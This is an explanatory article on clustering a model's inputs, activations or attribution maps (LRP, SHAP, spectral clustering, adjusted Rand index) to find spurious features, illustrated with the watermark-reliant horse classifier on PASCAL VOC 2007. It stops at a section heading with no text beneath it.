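# Clustering inputs, activations or attributions to explain a model

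## What can be clustered when explaining a model, and how is it done?

Clustering divides items into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble other items. It needs no labels because it forms the groups from the numbers that describe each item. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, use clustering to get an overview of a model's behaviour on a whole dataset, where reading explanations one example at a time would take too long. They first have to choose which numbers describe each example. These can be the input itself, the activations it produces inside the model, or attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to the model's output.

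An image classifier may label a few hundred photographs "horse" for one reason or for several, and its accuracy does not show which. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. Their average precision on horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, a copyright watermark near the bottom edge, and the Fisher vector classifier had come to rely on it. The tag is a spurious feature, meaning that it occurs with the label in the data but nobody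 intended the model to use it. The photographs therefore fall into at least two groups by the reason for their label, and a researcher who does not yet know about the tag needs to describe the examples in a way that separates those groups.

### Three tables with the same rows

Each way of describing the examples, or data type, produces a table with one row per example, and only the columns differ between tables. The input table holds raw features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a patient's age and blood pressure. The activation table holds the values that the model's hidden units, the small computing elements between input and output, take when the model processes each example. The researcher picks a layer, and each unit in it becomes a column. The attribution table holds scores for how much each input feature, or each hidden unit, contributed to a chosen output on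 each example. An example's scores over all its input features form its attribution map, which for a photograph can be drawn as a heatmap of the same shape.

A small Atari-playing network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied illustrates the sizes involved. Its input is four successive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so each row of the input table has 28,224 numbers. Its last hidden layer has 512 units, so each row of the activation table has 512 numbers. The network outputs four numbers, each an estimate of the long-term reward for one possible move. An attribution map explains one of these outputs and also has 28,224 numbers, but their values differ between moves such as "go left" and "fire".

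| Data type | What one row holds | Depends on the model? | Depends on a chosen output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Pixel or feature values | No | No |
| Activations | Values of the units in one layer | Yes | No |
| Attributions | Contribution scores for input features or hidden units | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can also cluster hidden-layer attributions, which assign scores to the units of a hidden layer instead of to the input features. Some researchers studying language models cluster parameter gradients, which measure how the loss on one example would change with each of the model's weights.

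"Clustering activations" can mean clustering either the rows or the columns of the activation table. Clustering the rows groups examples that produce similar states in the model. Clustering the columns groups neurons that respond alike across the examples, which describes the model's parts instead of the dataset. Someone who wants to know why the model reaches its label for some horse photographs in a different way than for others has to cluster the rows.

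*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats the clustering of inputs or activations as a primitive form of explanation. The clustering serves as a coarse stand-in for the model. One finds the cluster an example belongs to and predicts that the model will treat the example as it treats a typical member. The prediction can be wrong, so the explanation is falsifiable, and the number of clusters controls how simple it is. Its weakness, according to the paper, is that it gives no causal account of the steps from input to output. Attributions are defined in terms of the output, but they are still calculations about the model, and one can check whether a high-scoring feature drives the output only by changing that feature.

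### Computing attributions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. At each step the relevance of a unit flows to the units below it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above (typically the activation of i times the weight of the connection), and zⱼ for the sum of all contributions to j. The relevance of unit i is then

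Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

If a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1 from two lower units, those units get relevance 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the input features' scores add up to the output: Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x).

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer only if there are no bias terms, the constants that units add whatever their input. Biases absorb part of the relevance, so the input scores no longer sum exactly to the output. Contributions can also be negative, and where positive and negative ones nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares become very large. Practitioners therefore use variants of the rule. One adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and another gives extra weight to positive contributions.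 Two attribution maps of the same prediction may thus differ only because they were computed with different rules.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP values on them, with features in the role of players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is a weighted average of what the expectation gains when i joins the features already known:

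φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that does not contain i. The weights are equivalent to averaging over all orders of revealing the features. When no feature is known, v is the mean prediction, which is the baseline. The SHAP values of an example add up to its prediction minus the baseline.

For example, a model might output 1 if two yes-or-no features are both present and 0 otherwise. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the baseline, or average output, is 1/4. For an input with both features, knowing that one is present raises the expected output to 1/2, and knowing that both are present raises it to 1. Each feature adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 3/8. The two SHAP values sum to 3/4, the prediction of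 1 minus the baseline.

For a linear model with independent features the formula collapses to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. A feature that has no weight in the model scores zero on every row, however much it varies in the data. (Lundberg and Lee's statement of this result prints the model's intercept as the baseline, but the scores add up only if one uses the mean prediction.)

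The choice of baseline also affects the scores. Samek and colleagues also describe a version that sets missing features to zero, so the reference point is the output on an all-zero input instead of the average over a population. A patient's age can then score high against one baseline and near zero against the other.

Computing time also affects which method researchers use, because every row of the table needs its own attribution map. The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so computing exact SHAP values for images is infeasible, and researchers approximate them by sampling. LRP needs only one backward pass. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Samek and colleagues computed about 204 explanations per second with LRP and 2.4 with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the drop in the output.

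Whatever the method, an attribution always explains one chosen output. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a train that shows both a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles receive positive relevance when they explain the network's raw score for the class "passenger car", but the locomotive's relevance turns negative when they explain the log-odds of that class. The log-odds compare the class with all the competing classes, and the locomotive is evidence for one of those. A researcher who builds an attribution table for the horse photographs should therefore explain the same quantity in every row. Otherwise, some of the clusters may only reflect which output each row explains.

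### From a table to groups

The three clustering algorithms common in this field all work from distances or similarities between rows, so the scale of the numbers matters. LRP scores add up to the output, so a photograph with twice the "horse" score will tend to have larger numbers throughout its attribution map. Clustering the raw maps may then mostly separate photographs with high scores from those with low ones. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend normalising the maps first, for example by blurring and standardising them.

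The simplest algorithm is k-means. The user fixes the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the rows, often at random. It assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. No round increases the total squared distance between rows and their centres. The result can depend on the starting positions, so people usually run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest total. K-means suits compact, roughly round groups but will cut a long curved group into pieces. To choose k, users can compare runs with different values of k on an index such as Calinski–Harabasz, which divides the spread between cluster centres by the spread within clusters, after adjusting both for the number of clusters and rows.

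Ward's method builds a hierarchy of clusters. Each row starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance between rows and their cluster centres. For clusters of sizes a and b whose centres are a distance d apart, merging adds ab/(a + b) × d². The merges form a tree, which the user can cut at different heights to get coarser or finer groupings without rerunning the algorithm. The algorithm cannot undo an early merge that later looks poor.

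Spectral clustering takes a less direct route, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out in detail. It begins by turning the table into a similarity graph. Each example becomes a node, and an edge joins two examples if one is among the nearest neighbours of the other. The matrix W records the weight of every edge, with zero where there is none. The diagonal matrix D records each node's degree, the sum of its edge weights. The graph's Laplacian matrix is

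L = D − W

Its use becomes clear if one gives every example i a number fᵢ. Multiplying out shows that

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

This quantity is small when connected examples have similar numbers, and it is zero only when the number is constant within each connected piece of the graph. So L has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has connected pieces, and the corresponding eigenvectors distinguish those pieces.

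Suppose six examples form two separate triangles with edges of weight 1. The eigenvalues of L are then 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. If an edge of weight 0.1 joins the triangles, the graph is connected and only one eigenvalue is zero, but the next is about 0.06, while the other four are 3 or slightly above. Real data nearly always look like this second graph, with groups that are weakly connected to each other. The jump from 0.06 to 3 is the eigengap, and the usual heuristic is to choose k so that the first k eigenvalues are very small and the next is much larger.

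To assign examples to clusters, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors of the k smallest eigenvalues and writes them side by side as columns. Each example's row gives its k new coordinates, and k-means clusters the examples using these coordinates. Because the graph links only near neighbours, a long curved group can stay in one cluster. Many applications use a normalised Laplacian, which divides out the degrees, and von Luxburg recommends it when the degrees vary widely. The SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) pipeline applies spectral clustering to attribution maps.

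The eigengap heuristic works best when the groups are already obvious. Following an example of von Luxburg's, Lapuschkin and colleagues drew points from four normal distributions centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the groups did not overlap and four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4 there was still a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue, but at 0.8 the gap had disappeared. A missing gap may therefore mean either that there are no groups or that the groups overlap.

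Von Luxburg reports that results can also be quite sensitive to how the graph is built, and she knew of no well-founded rule for building it. Her rule of thumb is to set the number of neighbours to roughly the logarithm of the number of examples, which is five or six for 300 photographs. With too few neighbours, the graph may break into more pieces than the number of clusters requested, and the algorithm will then return those pieces as clusters whether or not they are meaningful. It seems wise to repeat the analysis with several neighbour counts before reading much into a small cluster.

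### What t-SNE and UMAP pictures can show

Papers in this area often show their clusters as coloured groups of points in a two-dimensional plot, usually made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both methods are designed to keep rows that are close neighbours in the table close together in the plot. A researcher can use the plot to find examples worth inspecting, or to notice a tight group of points that a clustering has split.

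The picture is poor evidence for much else. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances between points in data with hundreds or thousands of columns, and these methods give up the long distances to preserve the short ones. The width of an island and the space between two islands may therefore mean little, and changing the settings can split one island or merge several. A match between islands and cluster colours does not necessarily confirm the clusters either. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed the t-SNE positions for their horse photographs from the same neighbour graph they had used for spectral clustering, so the two were likely to agree. They describe the picture as optional and not, strictly speaking, part of the analysis.

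### Measuring agreement between two clusterings

Since the three tables share their rows, clusterings of any two of them divide up the same examples, and one can compare the results without reference to the columns. The standard measure is the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of examples. Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, gives a compact form. With n examples there are M = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Let A be the number of pairs that one clustering puts together, B the number that the other puts together, and T the number that both put together. Then

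ARI = (T − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M)

AB/M is the value of T expected by chance, given the cluster sizes. Identical clusterings score 1, chance agreement scores about 0, and agreement below chance scores below 0.

Suppose clustering the pixels of six photographs gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while clustering their attribution maps gives {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, so that the two clusterings differ only in where they place photograph 3. Then M = 15, A = 6, B = 7 and T = 4. The chance term is 2.8, and the index is 1.2/3.7, or about 0.32. The older, unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs on which the clusterings agree, which here is 10/15, or 0.67. Its weakness is that it counts every pair that both clusterings keep apart as an agreement, and most pairs are kept apart when there are many clusters. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives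 an example of a comparison table with randomly chosen entries, for which the unadjusted index is 0.677 and the adjusted index is −0.014.

"Chance" here means randomly shuffling the examples among clusters of fixed sizes. Gates and Ahn (2017) object in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* that k-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, and that a different model of randomness can change which pairs of clusterings count as most alike. Small differences between two values of the index are therefore weak evidence.

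A more serious limitation for anyone looking for spurious features is that indices of this family mostly reflect agreement on the large clusters and carry little or no information about the small ones, as Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) show in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*. For example, one clustering might split 300 horse photographs into two groups of 150, while another finds the same two groups but separates ten watermarked photographs from one of them. The adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings is 0.94, which most readers would take for near-perfect agreement, although only those ten photographs expose the fault in the model.

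## Why can clusters of inputs, activations and attributions disagree?

The input, activation and attribution tables have different columns, so the distance between two examples depends on the table. Two photographs that are close in one table can be far apart in another, and if this happens for enough pairs, the clusters differ. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) uses such pairs to compare two models' activations on the same inputs. It links inputs that are close in one model's activations but far apart in the other's, then clusters the inputs by these links.

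### Linear models

For a linear model one can work out exactly which differences between examples each distance counts. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, f(x) = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose the features are independent and one knows only some of them. The expected output then contains wᵢxᵢ for every known feature, and wᵢ times the feature's mean for every unknown one. Learning feature i swaps its mean for its actual value, so the expectation changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), no matter which other features one already knew. A Shapley value averages these changes, and here they are all equal, which is why φᵢ(x) reduces to this one product. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof in full. When one subtracts the scores of a second example y, the mean cancels:

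φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(y) = wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

For a linear model with weights wᵢ, the squared distance between two input rows is Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)², and the squared distance between their attribution rows is Σᵢ wᵢ²(xᵢ − yᵢ)². Clustering the attributions therefore amounts to clustering the inputs after multiplying each feature by its weight, so a feature with zero weight has no effect on the clusters.

The effect can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. Only three of the ten features kept a non-zero weight: body mass index (399), one blood serum measurement (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The dataset has all ten features on a common scale, so the weights are comparable. A difference in body mass index adds about 6,600 times as much to the squared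 distance between two patients' attributions as an equal difference in blood pressure. Clustering the inputs would therefore group patients by all ten features, while clustering the attributions would group them almost entirely by body mass index and the serum measurement. The attribution clusters describe the model better, but they don't necessarily describe the disease better, because the model explained only 35% of the variance in progression and some of what it left out may matter medically.

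The rescaling also removes the dependence on units. If a table holds incomes in dollars and heights in metres, any distance between its rows treats some number of dollars as equivalent to a metre. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the squared differences in height by 10,000, which can change the clusters even though the data describe the same people. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, proposed clustering attributions partly for this reason and called it "supervised clustering". Every attribution is in the units of the model's output, so a difference of 0.1 means the same in every column. If the switch makes heights 100 times larger, an otherwise identical model has a weight for height that is 100 times smaller, so their product does not change. Sundararajan and Najmi formally require this of attribution methods. For example, a temperature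 should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

Standardising the input columns also removes the dependence on units, but it gives every feature the same spread, including features the model never uses. Supervised clustering instead uses the model to set the scale of each column. Whether this produces more useful groups on real tables needs to be tested.

The explanation so far assumes that features are independent. When they are correlated, the attributions depend on how the method fills in the values it treats as unknown. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two common versions. Marginal Shapley values draw the unknown values from the dataset without regard to the known ones, and the linear formula still holds. Conditional Shapley values draw them from values that usually occur with the known ones, so a feature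 the model does not use can receive credit.

Suppose the output is x₁, and x₂ is a second feature with no weight. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Given only x₂, the expected output is 0.8x₂. Adding x₂ therefore changes the expected output by 0.8x₂ if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its conditional Shapley value is 0.4x₂. The unused feature again contributes to every distance between attributions. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index, where conditional values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. They regard marginal values as a description of the model's own formula and conditional values as a way to find hidden dependencies. Marginal values are therefore safer for someone who clusters attributions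 to find out which features the model uses.

### Size, direction and baseline

SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a baseline, so two examples with nearly equal attributions must have nearly equal outputs. But two patients can have the same predicted risk for different reasons, such as age for one and blood pressure for the other, and clustering the attributions will separate them.

A researcher interested in the relative sizes of the attributions, rather than the size of the prediction, can measure the angle between rows instead. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine distance, which is zero whenever one row is a positive multiple of the other. The distance between the attributions (1, 0.5) and (4, 2) is therefore zero, although the second prediction is four times as far from the baseline.

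The baseline matters less for clustering than for reading a single explanation, at least in linear models. Chen and colleagues give an example with a baseline of all zeros, in which being male scores 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1. The explanation for the same man therefore seems to change with the coding. But the gap between a man's score and a woman's is 10 under both codings, so ordinary distances between rows are unchanged. The angles between rows do change, because moving the baseline shifts every row by the same amount and so changes their directions. In images, a baseline can also hide a feature. Chen and colleagues point out that a pixel that matches the baseline can receive no credit. With a black baseline, black lettering in a watermark would score zero, and a cluster of watermarked photographs might go unnoticed.

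### Nonlinear models

Most neural networks are built from rectified linear units, which output relu(z), meaning z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For such a network without bias terms, Samek and colleagues show that the basic LRP rule gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In a nonlinear network, the slope of the output with respect to feature i takes the place of the weight wᵢ. This slope depends on the example, so attributions can scale the same feature differently for different examples. Examples that activate the same units have the same slopes, so attribution distances between them behave as in the linear case. Two nearby inputs that activate different units can have very different attribution maps, and two distant inputs can have the same map.

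Gradients can also be noisy. Samek and colleagues fed the image network VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Clusters of raw gradient maps may therefore partly reflect noise. Some LRP rules smooth the gradient, and so does averaging it over slightly altered copies of the input.

Attribution methods also divide credit differently where features interact, and this alone can decide whether two examples fall in the same cluster. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. They compare the method with Shapley values on the function min(x₁, x₂), which outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero. For the input (1, 3), integrated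 gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller number, for attributions of (1, 0), while Shapley values split it equally, (½, ½). If we add a second input, (3, 1), its integrated gradients are (0, 1), but its Shapley values are again (½, ½). Clustering on integrated gradients would therefore separate two inputs that have identical Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

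### Four examples that group in two ways

A small network shows the disagreement at its most extreme. It has three inputs, of which x₁ and x₂ are never negative, and three hidden units:

h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = relu(x₂), h₃ = relu(x₃)

The output is h₁ + h₂, which equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. The unit h₃ responds to x₃, but h₃ does not affect the output. The attributions below are Shapley values with a zero baseline, so an unknown feature counts as 0.

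| Example | Input | Hidden activations | Input attributions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 5) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| B | (1, 0, −5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| C | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| D | (0, 1, −5) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |

For A, setting x₁ to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 regardless of which other feature values are known, so x₁ receives all of the attribution. For C, the same is true of x₂. The third feature never changes the output, so its attribution is always zero.

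In the input table, the squared distance is 2 between A and C and 100 between A and B, so the two clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, split by the sign of x₃. The hidden activations give the same clusters, with squared distances of 2 and 25. In the attribution table, A and B are identical, as are C and D, so the clusters are {A, B} and {C, D}. The outputs alone give no groups, since every example scores 1, but the attributions show which feature produced the 1.

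No pair of examples shares a cluster in both groupings. The adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which Chacón and Rastrojo (2020) proved to be the lowest possible value in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*. The documentation for scikit-learn's widely used *adjusted_rand_score* gives the same pair of groupings as its example of discordant labels. Such a low value is unlikely on real data, however. With 100 copies of each of the four examples, the clusters would still cut across each other in the same way, but the index would be about −0.003, very close to the value expected by chance.

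Dividing x₃ by 100 reduces the squared distance between A and B in the input table from 100 to 0.01, while A and C stay 2 apart. The input clusters become {A, B} and {C, D}, the same as the attribution clusters, which do not change. So in this example, the input and attribution clusters disagreed only because of the scale of a feature that the model does not use. The activation clusters also change, unless one multiplies the weight from x₃ to h₃ by 100 so that h₃ takes the same values as before.

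The attribution clusters depend on the version of Shapley values. With the four examples as the dataset, marginal values are (¼, −¼, 0) for A and B and (−¼, ¼, 0) for C and D, which preserves the grouping. Conditional values are all zero because every example in the dataset has an output of 1, so learning a feature never changes the expected output. All four examples then have the same attributions, and clustering can't separate them.

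### Different routes to the same attribution

Conversely, two inputs can have identical input attributions even though the network processes them through different hidden units. Suppose a network has one input feature, x, and two hidden units, relu(x) and relu(−x), and outputs their sum, which is the absolute value of x. The activations are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1, but the output is 1 both times. The attributions have to add up to the output minus its baseline value, which is 0. Since x is the only feature, its attribution is 1 in both cases.

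Attributions to the hidden units do separate the two cases. The unit relu(x) receives all the attribution at x = 1, and relu(−x) receives it at x = −1. In the four-example network, hidden-layer attributions are (1, 0, 0) for A and B and (0, 1, 0) for C and D. They are zero for the unused unit h₃, which dominated the activation distances, but still show which unit produced the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same output for every input should receive the same input attributions, however differently they are built, a property they call implementation invariance. Shapley values have this property because their formula uses only the model's outputs. LRP lacks it in general, but LRP's basic rule has it for the bias-free networks above, where the rule reduces to input times slope. The property applies only when the rest of the explanation stays fixed.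 *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which computes attributions along assumed causal links between features, proves the property for a given causal graph and predicts that the scores will change with the graph.

The scale of a hidden unit's activations is arbitrary, just as the units used to measure height or income are. If we multiply all the weights into a rectified linear unit and its bias by 10, and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. But the unit's column in the activation table is now ten times as large and may dominate the clustering. Hidden-layer attributions avoid this problem, as input attributions do for inputs, because the smaller outgoing weights offset the larger activation.

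Training can distort activation distances too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks trained to use every feature equally, with each determining exactly one output. The features still took up unequal shares of the learned activations, depending on how complex they were, how common they were in the data and when the network learned them. *Representation biases* (2025) attributes part of the imbalance to learning order, because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the activations. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest of the imbalance arises because networks tend to spread a nonlinear feature thinly over many dimensions.

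Suppose two features matter equally to a model's outputs, but changing the first moves the activations by a distance of 3 and changing the second moves them by 1. The first feature contributes nine times as much to squared distances, so splitting the activations into two clusters will most likely separate examples by that feature. A clear split in activation space therefore shows that the model represents some difference between the examples, but not that its output relies on that difference more than on others.

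Image clusters can also disagree because attribution maps depend on position, while deep activations may depend on it less. An attribution map has one value per pixel, so two maps are close only if their relevance falls in roughly the same place. A unit deep in an image network, however, may respond to a watermark in any corner. *Cluster Paths* (2025) groups images by their activations and compares the groups with pixel attributions on celebrity portraits. It concludes that the attributions show where in the image the network attends and the groups show which concepts it attends to. The comparison covers only four portraits, but the first half of the conclusion follows from the fact that an attribution map assigns relevance to individual pixels.

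### What equal activations guarantee

Suppose that everything the network computes passes through one layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the vector of activations in that layer. If two examples have the same activations there, they also have the same activations in every later layer and the same output. Their attributions to the units of that layer and all later ones are the same too, provided they explain the same output against the same baseline. Clustering at that layer or any later one can't separate the two examples, so the choice of layer limits what clustering can find.

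Two inputs can produce the same activations but have different input attributions. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, relu(x₁ + x₂), whose value is the output. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce an activation of 1 and an output of 1. But the output comes entirely from x₁ in the first case and from x₂ in the second, so the input attributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Skip connections, which many modern networks have, break the guarantee because they carry values around a layer and add them back in later. Suppose a third input bypasses the hidden unit in this network, making the output relu(x₁ + x₂) + x₃. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 4) then have the same hidden activation but outputs of 1 and 5. A researcher can restore the guarantee by recording the values after the skip connection rejoins the main path.

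Clustering also groups rows that are close but seldom exactly equal. If the later layers amplify small differences in activations, two examples in one tight cluster may receive opposite labels. A large difference in activations may also have no effect on the output, as with h₃ in the four-example network.

### Explaining each example for its own class

A classifier has one score per class, and many tools explain the score of the predicted class by default. That is reasonable for a single image, but different rows of the table may then explain the scores of different classes, which can distort the clusters.

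Suppose a model's score for "cat" is x₁ and its score for "dog" is x₂. Of two borderline images, it calls (1.1, 1.0) a cat and (1.0, 1.1) a dog. By default, each image is explained for its predicted class, so with a zero baseline the attributions are (1.1, 0) and (0, 1.1), which are 1.56 apart. If both images were explained for "cat", the attributions would be (1.1, 0) and (1.0, 0), only 0.1 apart. The default puts the attributions for all predicted cats on one axis and those for all predicted dogs on the other. Clustering them then returns the predicted labels, which the researcher already had, so the separation is not evidence that the model has two strategies.

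The default can also merge examples that should stay separate. In a model with two classes, "ill" and "healthy", the score for "healthy" may be the score for "ill" with the sign reversed. A patient whose two test results are above average by 3 and 1 might get the attributions (3, 1) for "ill". A patient whose results are below average by the same amounts then gets (3, 1) for "healthy", so both patients are put in the same cluster.

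Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found a related problem in single explanations. They prove that the features a method such as SHAP selects to explain the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the whole input does, because the selection may leave out evidence for other classes. Explaining the true label is worse, since the selected features can then predict the label better than the whole input can. In their example, the full discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but the chance appears to be 80% if the explanation drops "denies" from "denies chest pain". They did not study clustering, but every row of a table built from such explanations contains information about the label.

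The simplest fix is to explain the same class for every example, or to cluster only examples with the same predicted class. To compare cats with dogs, one can explain the difference between the cat and dog scores for every image. The borderline images then have attributions of (1.1, −1.0) and (1.0, −1.1), which are 0.14 apart.

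## What did clustering images and attribution maps side by side reveal?

For small networks, one can work out by hand why inputs and attributions cluster differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on real data in the 2019 study that introduced SpRAy. The main text clusters only attribution maps, but a supplement runs the same algorithm on the underlying photographs and game frames. The supplement covers two image classifiers on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007 and two networks that play Atari games. Later studies have reused the design. For example, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain scans.

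### The SpRAy procedure

SpRAy computes an LRP attribution map for every example, shrinks the maps to a common size, applies spectral clustering to them, looks for eigengaps and optionally plots the maps with t-SNE. A person then has to look at members of each group and work out what they have in common, for example that the relevance sits on a copyright tag. Only the grouping is automatic, although the main text describes the summary of strategies as produced "without any human interaction".

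Lapuschkin and colleagues analysed the test photographs of each PASCAL VOC class separately. They reduced every attribution map to a 20 × 20 grid by summing the relevance in each cell, and resized every photograph to 20 × 20 by ordinary image interpolation. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave qualitatively the same results. They chose the number of neighbours in the graph using von Luxburg's logarithm rule. Every link had weight 1, and using distances as weights instead changed the eigenvalues only slightly. They used a normalised Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

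The Fisher vector classifier summarizes eight areas separately: the whole picture, three strips and four quadrants, so it can learn to count a pattern as evidence only when it appears near the bottom. The neural network was trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, before the researchers fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC. Averaged over all 20 classes, its average precision was 72.1%, compared with 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier.

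### One set of horse photographs, two models

For the class "horse", the eigenvalues of the Fisher vector maps jumped after the third and again after the fourth, which indicates several well-separated groups. The eigenvalues for the photographs themselves made their largest jump after the first, so the photographs formed one connected group, as did the neural network's maps.

The main text describes four groups of Fisher vector maps. In one, the relevance falls on a horse and rider, and in another it falls on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The other two contain photographs with the copyright tag, one in portrait format and the other in landscape. The supplement describes the two tag groups as clearly separate from the main cloud of points. The hurdle group lies closer to the rest, and this difference probably explains why there was a jump after the third eigenvalue as well as the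 fourth.

The classifier used the same tag in two clusters, so clusters and strategies need not match one to one. Squeezing tall and wide pictures into the same square grid changes the tag's shape and relative position, which is enough to put their attribution maps in different clusters.

Spectral clustering assigns cluster labels even when there is no eigengap, so the supplement could also show groups for the photographs and the network's maps. The photographs divided by the layout and colours of the scene. The network's maps divided roughly into those dominated by a horse and rider and those where other things in the picture counted against "horse". Without an eigengap, neither division is strong evidence of distinct clusters.

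The same photographs, with the same labels, fell into several groups for one model and a single group for the other. Clustering the photographs could not have revealed this difference, because both models had the same inputs. Comparing accuracies would not have revealed it either. When Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the two models' average precision by class, the classes that stood out were birds (46% for the Fisher vector classifier against 81% for the network), dogs (42% against 76%) and sheep (50% against 74%). The models performed about equally on horses, boats and aeroplanes, where SpRAy had flagged suspicious strategies.

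The researchers attribute the network's immunity to the tag partly to its earlier training on ImageNet. ImageNet has categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse), so the network already had features for horse-like animals. Not all deep networks are immune. *This looks more like that* (2021) examines a network that classifies images by comparing them with learned prototypes. On PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the network's horse prototypes focused on the watermark text.

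### Removing and inserting the tag

Before anyone clustered the two classifiers' attribution maps, largely the same group had compared them by eye and found the watermark, as Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) describe in *Analyzing Classifiers*. The horse result is therefore better read as a check that SpRAy recovers a known fault than as a discovery.

Edits to the photographs confirmed the fault. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. Relevance disappeared from the tag's corner of the map and stayed the same elsewhere. The same edit hardly changed the neural network's output. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They show these edits on individual photographs and give no average effect over all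 the tagged ones.

They also compared how many horses each model found in photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses in tagged photographs, while the network was largely unaffected. This comparison covers the whole class, but it is weaker evidence than editing a photograph, because the tagged photographs come from one horse-themed website and may be alike in other ways.

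Such a comparison can wrongly suggest that both models use the hurdles, because both did better on photographs that contained them. Only the Fisher vector attribution maps had relevance on the hurdles themselves. The network's maps put it on the horse in mid-jump and on the rider's knees. Photographers tend to take such jumps from the front, which gives a tall, narrow view of the horse that the network recognised easily. The researchers report no test on photographs with the hurdles edited out, so the evidence for this cluster comes from the maps and is weaker than the evidence for the tag.

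### Aeroplanes and padded borders

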